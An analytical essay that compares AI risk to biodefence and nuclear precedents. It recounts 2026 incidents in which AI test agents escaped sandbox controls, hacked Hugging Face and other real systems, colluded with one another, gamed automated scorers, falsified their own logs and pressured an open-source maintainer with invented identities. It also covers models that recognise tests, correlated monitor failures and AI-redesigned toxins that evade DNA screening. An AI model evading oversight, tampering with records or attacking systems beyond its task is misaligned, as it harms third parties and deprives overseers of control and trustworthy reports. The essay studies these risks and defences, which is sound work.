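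Independent funders also need a reason to act. Sandberg observes that competition and a shared sense of importance have rarely been enough on their own to advance green technologies. Commercial money for AI security will go first to serving customers who can pay, which excludes the town council.

Buterin objects to concentrated control because he distrusts any defence that depends on the right people being in charge. He points out that Covid-19 may have come from research on making viruses more dangerous, which several major governments had funded. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from AI safety rules, although he considers armed forces the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

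Restricted access relies on the assumption he rejects. It protects people only while the companies choose well, keep their models from being stolen, and stay on good terms with a government that can switch the models off for everyone. The June order is the best support so far for his argument, because defenders outside the United States lost a tool overnight for reasons they could not examine. The order also shows why a government might want this power if it believes a dangerous model's safeguards have failed.

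Buterin's own emergency brake is designed to avoid favouritism. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed an approval each week. Each approval would apply to every chip in the world, so the bodies could not cut off a single country or company without stopping everyone. An access programme instead judges customers one at a time, which helps distinguish a hospital from a criminal but also makes favouritism possible.

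Buterin's approach works best for protection that no company can withdraw once people have it, such as a memory-safe program or an air filter. It works much less well for AI models that find flaws, because decentralising such a model means releasing its weights, and attackers can then use it too. To pass Buterin's test, a tool must be naturally better at protecting than at destroying, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 is.

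Open-weight models limit the case for gatekeepers just as much. Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who gets a capability first, but only until another developer publishes an equivalent open-weight model, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Once such a model is available, a volunteer whom both companies have turned away can rent computers and use it to search for flaws without permission. An attacker can do the same, and needs to find only one flaw that the volunteer has not yet fixed.

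## When the AI system is itself the threat

Identity checks and restricted access protect against people who would misuse a model, but not against a misaligned model, which could be dangerous even when an approved hospital runs it for a good purpose. Biodefence research is the closest precedent, because the US government traced the anthrax letters to someone inside the defence programme. In that case, though, the danger came from a scientist rather than from the vaccines he worked on.

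### A danger that begins before release

If the model itself is the attacker, it has a new capability as soon as the developer has trained it, so defenders outside the company have no time to prepare.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during a July 2026 test of how well several of OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws, agents got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so Hugging Face could not have used that model to search its own systems for flaws first.

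Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

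The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. So the main findings about the attack have outside support, but the explanation of how the behaviour arose in training comes from OpenAI alone.

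A developer also has powers over a model that no health service has over a virus. It can stop every copy that it runs, repeat the same situation thousands of times, and read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not been running that monitoring on these tests. One team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

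### A threat that can respond to the defence

Viruses mutate by chance, and a variant that evades a vaccine spreads only once enough people have immunity. An AI agent can plan ahead by reading about a defence, working out how it might operate and looking for a way round it before anyone switches the defence on.

The agents in the July attack did this with the automated scorer that marked their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected it to check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so this work did not improve their scores.

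At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. When the agents' reasoning mentioned a motive, it was to deceive the scorer, not a human investigator. Investigators need accurate records whatever the motive, so a developer has to keep its logs where the agents can't change them.

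Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Defenders who study one agent at a time could easily miss this, since the agent taking the risk gains nothing from it.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour in the institute's own tests that month. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm.

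AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, as the table shows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two models is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the nine runs were not independent failures. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused.

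### What the faulty tests explain

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

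Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target, and for most of each run they reasoned as if the real systems were part of the exercise. A security professional with the same instructions might have made the same mistake at first.

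The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

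Each organisation's test had faults that made bad behaviour more likely, but the faults leave something unexplained in every case.

| Organisation | What was wrong with the test | What that does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some tasks were impossible, and the usual safeguards were missing. | Agents attacked Hugging Face even after noting that this was unethical and outside their task. |
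| Anthropic | Models had internet access after Anthropic told them they had none. | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. |
| AISI | Nobody told the agents not to deceive people, and some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. | Some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. |

The impossible tasks clearly mattered at OpenAI. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Safeguards mattered too. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

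Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common over time, and the training process then rewarded them. The model counts as misaligned because it pursued a high score, including by looking for ways to cheat, when OpenAI wanted it to solve problems honestly.

The incidents show only a limited kind of misalignment. Anthropic saw no evidence in its own incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. None of the three reports shows a model with a secret, lasting aim, such as gaining power or preventing its own replacement. But the incidents do show that a model can attack strangers without such an aim, and giving it a hard task and rewarding it for finishing may be enough to cause this.

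### A system that can recognise a test

A virus infects volunteers in a vaccine trial the same way it infects anyone else, which is one reason a trial can predict what a vaccine will do. But an AI model may not behave the same way in a test as it does in deployment.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. They trained two of OpenAI's models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The models then took covert actions much less often in tests, but they also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this idea, and more common when they removed it. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from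 the models getting better at spotting tests.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1 per cent of cases that it takes for tests and in 10 per cent of cases that it takes for real use. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

Now suppose that new training changes only one thing, so that the model recognises 90 per cent of its tests:

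0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The measured rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, yet the model is no safer than before in what it takes for real use.

The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can do harm directly, as Mythos 5 showed when it took the real internet for a simulation. AISI could not establish when its agents recognised that they were affecting real people, and the evidence from its analysis so far is mixed. More realistic tests can measure behaviour better, but a model that has seen many of them may also be quicker to dismiss a real situation as another test.

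In the discussion below David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a commenter objected that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood, and that the answer to most practical questions is still "it depends". Manheim replied that immunologists at least have accepted, if expensive, ways to find the answer, such as laboratory tests followed by clinical trials. He thinks nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and that even deployment reveals little about later misuse. This claim is too strong for ordinary faults, which tests routinely catch, but fair for a fault that appears only when the model judges that nobody is testing it.

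### When defenders rely on the same model

Developers increasingly use AI models to watch other AI models, because agents produce far more text than people can read. Two monitors should be better than one, but only if they tend to miss different things. If each monitor misses a share p of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

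If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent. If they always fail together, both miss 10 per cent, so the second monitor adds nothing. Two copies of one model would probably be closer to 10 per cent, and a monitor may also share blind spots with the model it monitors.

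The July attack gives some idea of how similarly copies of a model can behave. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission. A few agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. The correlation between copies' choices is therefore high but not perfect.

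Vaccines have a milder version of this problem. Several Covid-19 vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus, so a mutation in that protein could weaken all of them at once. But developers could study the mutation with instruments the virus couldn't influence. An AI company that uses one model to investigate another lacks that independence unless it also involves people and simpler tools.

### AI systems that do alignment research

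The same question arises about using AI to make AI safe. Companies are already using AI to speed up capability research, so alignment research will probably need AI systems as researchers too if it is to move ahead of capability research, as Sandberg wants.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can reduce alignment failures that researchers can already measure. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power-seeking, and used a small open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for each. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train the model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

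The agents had to improve scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the study measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed 0.3 out of 0.6, or half the distance. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving two benchmarks and neglecting a third. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

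The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations that the researchers had not used to choose between methods.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

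Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

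The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and others tried to disguise a method that broke the rules. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code in advance and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so the count may leave out kinds of cheating that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook in its own work.

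#### Errors that nobody can measure

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) explains why success of this kind may not extend to the most important work. The argument concerns honest mistakes that look convincing, so it applies even if the AI system doesn't sabotage research.

Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use requires judging how much a benchmark reveals about real-world behaviour and how far dozens of separate results support one another. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways, and an AI system that learns from human approval will learn to satisfy that judgement. Its remaining mistakes will then tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

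Combining the evidence is harder still. Suppose ten experiments each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption, and would all be wrong if it were false, a 5 per cent chance that it is false means at least a 5 per cent chance that all ten are wrong. Adding more experiments that depend on the same assumption wouldn't bring the chance below 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing research to share more such assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same parameters and training.

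Scientists in other fields recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but a company that wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI system is safe may discover its mistake only after the system has done serious damage.

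The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly because of this argument, and they say their results may not apply to research that is hard to check. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The remaining disagreement is about how much of alignment people can turn into measurable problems.

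Automation could undermine differential development by speeding up capability research more than alignment research. Capability research has many tasks with clear scores, which suit automated researchers well. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only in work that lasts for days. If automation made alignment research five times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, alignment would fall further behind, even if the safety work itself produced no capability gains.

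### Whether defence has to succeed everywhere

If nobody can be sure that a model is aligned, society needs defences that limit what a misaligned one could do. Manheim doubts that such defences can cover enough. Pathogens attack their hosts' bodies, which he regards as almost fixed targets that have adapted to infection over a very long time. AI could do harm through computer systems, human bodies, courts, politics, infrastructure and the economy, few of which were built to withstand attack.

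A commenter objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that this changes little, because plants and animals are also fixed targets that have adapted to disease and that scientists increasingly understand. His answer works better for wild species than for modern crops. Farmers plant huge areas with nearly identical varieties, so one new disease can threaten a large part of a harvest, and the damage spreads to food prices and politics. Biology therefore has more weak points than he allows. Even so, AI has more ways to do harm, including helping someone make a pathogen.

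Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use this to argue against relying on defensive acceleration. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They argue that if advanced AI spreads widely, it will reach some terrorists whom the threat of retaliation can't deter. Defenders would then have to block every catastrophic weapon, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Scher expect some weapons, such as biological ones, to be much easier to use than to stop. They apply the same requirement to a misaligned AI, which could use any route that defenders had left open.

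Buterin's plan to build a defence against each route is exposed to this objection. Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, defences block each one 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker tries all five. The chance that every defence holds is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Making one of the five defences perfect raises the chance that all five hold only to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If an attacker can identify the weakest route and uses only that one, improving the other four defences achieves nothing.

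Defenders have better odds within a single route, because an attacker usually has to complete several steps and defenders need to catch only one. If an attack has five steps and each carries an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting it at some point is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Checks on DNA orders help for a related reason, since many different plans for a biological attack would have to go through them.

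Partial defences helped in 2026. An alert open-source maintainer stopped AISI's agent, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. But two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review had noticed nothing, even though Claude had used only basic techniques against them. A much more capable system would presumably make fewer mistakes and choose its route more carefully, so defenders would be less likely to detect it, even though detection would matter most in that case.

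Barnett and Scher concede that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks in practice. Their argument is strong against relying indefinitely on defence alone while AI keeps improving, but much weaker against using defence to gain time, provided that somebody uses the time to correct the system or shut it down. Buterin intends his emergency brake to provide that time.

### Reasons to doubt that AI will be an adversary

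Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe AI as an opponent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies, and that governments should prepare for catastrophic risks mainly by making society more resilient. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse. In a set of slides with the same title and argument, Narayanan concludes that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks but "we're on track".

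Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that criticises their view, summarises them as also expecting that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's work. They also argue that nobody will give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

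The 2026 incidents support much of this. Ordinary measures, such as limits on internet access, live monitoring and clear instructions, would have prevented much of the trouble. All three organisations have since tightened their controls, partly during the pauses that followed. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The agents were also less formidable than one would expect from the number of messages. They got in one another's way, ignored requests to stop and spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist.

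Developers have rated the risk as low too. In October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and METR reviewed the assessment and agreed. The events of 2026 don't contradict that rating, since they involved newer models and no catastrophe followed. But a low rating for one model is weak evidence about its successors. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to play down the danger, called the July attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it is possible for people to lose control of current models.

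The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that people will extend a system's powers only as it earns their trust. OpenAI's research model gained access to the internet and worked with hundreds of copies of itself without permission, and the company took weeks to understand what its staff had seen in May. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests that existing controls can contain most of this behaviour in existing models. But OpenAI measured the reduction after the attack, using a test it had designed around an attack it already understood.

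## Which lessons carry over to AI

A precedent that fits AI badly overall can still contain good advice. The earlier cases suggest six lessons, which depend to different degrees on separability, enough time, someone able to steer, and an external threat that does not respond to the defence.

### Prepare before the threat arrives

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This was possible because researchers had already studied a related coronavirus and learned how to hold its surface protein in a shape that trains the immune system well. That preparation nearly eliminated the design stage but shortened testing and manufacturing much less, and those took most of the rest of the year.

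Vaccine developers can leave the final design until they have seen the pathogen, because an epidemic takes weeks or months to spread. Software defenders often can't wait that long. GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours to turn a published Firefox fix into an attack, so a company that had only prepared to respond could have been too late. The lesson of preparing early still applies to AI, but defenders have to finish the protection in advance or leave only a step that takes hours.

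The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives an example of defenders acting before attackers. Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Google had built the agent before anyone knew about that flaw. One reported success is weak evidence, but the method doesn't require defenders to guess which flaw attackers will choose.

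Preparations such as repair staff, backups and spare vaccine factories pass the test of separability because they are of little use to an attacker. A tool that finds flaws does less well because an attacker can use it too. Most organisations can direct their own preparations, and general preparations still help when the threat changes.

Having enough time is the hardest condition to meet. A power company that needs years to replace its controllers has to act on a forecast. Sandberg thinks people can estimate future misuse better when a technology improves along a smooth trend. He gives the example of large language models, which would foreseeably enable new kinds of scams and disinformation by doing what earlier language software did, but better.

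The forecast doesn't have to be certain. If new controllers cost £10 million and would prevent a loss of £200 million, they are worth buying when the chance of such an attack exceeds 10/200, or 5 per cent. The company may still wait, because much of that loss would fall on people who lose power rather than on the company.

### Protect the target, whoever attacks

Metagenomic surveillance and memory-safe languages work the same way whether the threat comes from a criminal, an AI agent or nature, so the lesson from them applies to AI almost unchanged.

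*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to society as a whole. It distinguishes adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread, from measures that change what AI can do or who gets it. It compares this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. By one estimate it cites, 27 per cent of climate finance pays for adaptation.

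In their account, an AI capability causes damage in three steps after it has spread. Somebody uses it in a dangerous way, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Society can intervene before each step, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to staff at an arms manufacturer:

- For avoidance, the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
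- For defence, it trains staff to recognise such emails and lets very few of them open the most sensitive files.
- For remedy, it keeps some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

The three measures multiply. Expected loss can be written as

attempts × chance of success × loss per success

With 100 attempts a year, a 10 per cent chance of success and a loss of £1 million each time, the expected loss is £10 million. Halving each factor reduces it to 50 × 5% × £0.5 million, or £1.25 million, an eighth of the original. Three fairly ordinary measures can therefore greatly reduce the expected loss when combined. But there is no remedy for a disaster that kills most people, so any reduction has to come from avoidance and defence.

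Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes work until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. People could keep the final say over decisions such as a nuclear launch. Government agencies could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a critical role. These measures would help even if nobody intended harm, a case that few of the precedents had to cover.

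Human oversight is the weak point. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI systems may produce work that people can no longer check alone, so institutions would come to rely on AI auditors. An auditor built on the same model as the system it checks could miss the same faults. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as examples to prompt ideas and do not claim that any particular one would work.

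The *International AI Safety Report* found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to start measuring a society's resilience by defining the outcome that matters, such as coping with a forecast shock, and then identifying the capacities likely to influence it. This would help governments find weak spots, but a good score would still be a prediction of how well a society would cope, not evidence from an actual shock.

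Memory-safe code has a much better record. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw it found in a memory-safe program into a working exploit. The AI-assisted port of Bun suggests that developers can quickly make some old code safer. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is funding TRACTOR, a project to translate C programs into Rust automatically.

This kind of protection does well on two of the four tests, separability and threats that respond. It does worse on time, because old systems are widespread, and on steering, because thousands of owners have to act. Protecting each target separately can also leave gaps between them. Bengio and colleagues recount in the international report that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

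### Replace the risky design

The reactor programme replaced a dangerous fuel and left the reactors running. The equivalent for AI would be a system that does most of what people want without the feature that makes AI dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that feature is agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting in the world.

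In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. They hope it will help scientists with research, check the actions of AI agents, and make it safer to build still more capable AI.

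The system is supposed to weigh its theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

A theory therefore gains weight if it was plausible to begin with and explains the data well. To estimate the chance that an action will do harm, the system averages over its theories instead of trusting the likeliest one:

P(harm | data) = sum over theories of P(harm | theory) × P(theory | data)

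Suppose an AI agent wants to install a patch on a hospital's computers. One theory, with a weight of 0.9, gives a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm. Another, with a weight of 0.1, gives a 20 per cent chance. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

If the hospital tolerates at most a 1 per cent risk, Scientist AI blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would let it through.

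Two features of the training are meant to keep the system from developing goals. First, the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The system treats this as evidence that the company made the statement and leaves open whether the product is safe. Second, the training never rewards the system for what happens after somebody acts on a prediction, so the system has no incentive to manipulate people into making its predictions come true. As a further precaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist, because an election forecast, for example, might otherwise influence the vote.

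LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by LawZero researchers, argues for it formally. To cause serious harm despite its guardrails, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper assumes that such predictors are rare among the possible starting points of training and that training doesn't directly push towards them. Under those assumptions, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. How reassuring this is depends on whether the assumptions hold for a real model of frontier size, which a mathematical proof can't settle.

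Scientist AI does poorly on separability, where reactor fuel did best. Turning low-enriched fuel into a bomb requires an enrichment plant, but a short program might be enough to turn a good predictor into an agent. The program would query the predictor about which of several actions would best achieve a goal, then carry out the answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor in an agentic system. In its design, separate code takes any actions and a guardrail withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high, but somebody with a copy of the predictor could leave the guardrail out.

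The other difficulty is finding people who will accept a less useful product. Reactor operators gave up little, because engineers designed the new fuel to keep the reactors performing well. The United States also had a strong bargaining position as a supplier. From 1992, American law allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors whose operators agreed to convert once a suitable replacement existed. Conversion went slowest where the replacement was not yet good enough. Several high-performance reactors in the United States itself had not converted by 2025, because the denser fuel they needed was still in development.

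Some customers would lose little with Scientist AI. A drug researcher may want a list of promising molecules, and an insurer may want the probability of a flood. But a company that wants AI to write software, answer customers and book deliveries is paying for the agency that Bengio wants to remove. Bengio acknowledged in an interview reported in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) that most leading laboratories still favour agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. A company that switched to Scientist AI alone would lose customers to the others, and no government controls the supply of AI the way the United States controlled much of the supply of uranium.

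Funding is also a problem for LawZero. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at $40 million, perhaps in Canadian dollars. Bengio hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models.

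So the lesson currently fails for AI, because the substitute is unproven at scale, easy to turn back into an agent and unattractive to the biggest customers. Scientist AI has better prospects as a guardrail, which is a safety technology and doesn't require anyone to give up agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it could in principle check any agent, however it was built. It might also share fewer of an agent's blind spots than a second copy of the same model would, because it is trained differently. But Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so Scientist AI would have to keep up with frontier models.

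### Put checks where suppliers are few

Governments could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret. As Sandberg recounts, they had more success restricting the raw materials, processes and key components, because a bomb is hard to engineer without them. The lesson for AI is to look for something that dangerous projects need and few suppliers sell.

In biology, synthetic DNA fits that description. Controlling the design tools would be much harder. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. But anyone who wants to use a design needs the DNA, and most customers order it from specialist companies. Many of these companies use software to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.

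In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether biosecurity screening software could recognise proteins that AI had redesigned. They used open-source tools to produce more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and submitted them to four screening systems. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

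The screening systems reliably recognised the original proteins but missed many variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one system caught only about 23 per cent of the variants and that some ricin variants escaped detection completely. Jake Beal, a co-author whose team makes screening software, had already tried 10,000 versions of one toxin, and his software caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

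The researchers then worked with the software's makers on an update. Ticong puts the average detection rate after the update at 72 per cent, while the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, puts it at 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure covers only the variants that computer models rated most likely to work, while the 72 per cent figure seems to cover all of them. Detection clearly improved a great deal, but the 23 per cent figure comes from a single system and can't be compared directly with the 97 per cent average.

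In heise online's *Study*, Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig points out that the researchers predicted the danger by computer but did not confirm it in a laboratory, and that making such proteins still takes considerable expertise. Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University objects to the suggestion that scientists had ignored the problem, saying they had been working on it for two to three years.

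The update took 10 months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. That is about 43 weeks, far longer than the 17-week defence window for software, and the design tools were already public when the work began. Defenders could tolerate the delay because so few people try to order dangerous DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier that employs one of the study's co-authors, told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), he contrasts this with computer security, where many people are constantly trying to break in.

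Rare attackers create a different problem, false alarms. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and the software catches 97 per cent of malicious orders but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real attempt, and a trained person would have to review each one. An update that catches more variants is useful only if reviewers can still keep up with the alarms.

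Screening also has to cover the whole market. If companies with 80 per cent of sales use software that catches 97 per cent of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a company at random has a 78 per cent chance of being caught, but screening will not catch a buyer who finds a company that does not screen. In 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, no country legally required companies to screen, although an industry group representing most of the market had a voluntary protocol. *Closing the implementation gap* argues for common European rules and describes free, open-source screening software, which gives small suppliers one less reason not to screen. Sandberg adds that benchtop machines for making DNA will need their own safeguards, since their users may no longer have to order it.

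DNA screening passes the separability test as long as researchers keep the details of the screening's weaknesses private, because recognising a dangerous sequence doesn't make anyone better at producing it. It passes the steering test only where every supplier takes part. Attackers do adapt to screening, so the software needs regular updates.

Advanced AI chips have even fewer suppliers than synthetic DNA. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. But a DNA supplier can see which sequence a customer wants, while a chip supplier can see only how many chips are ordered. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or hackers, and their owner can change how they are used at any time.

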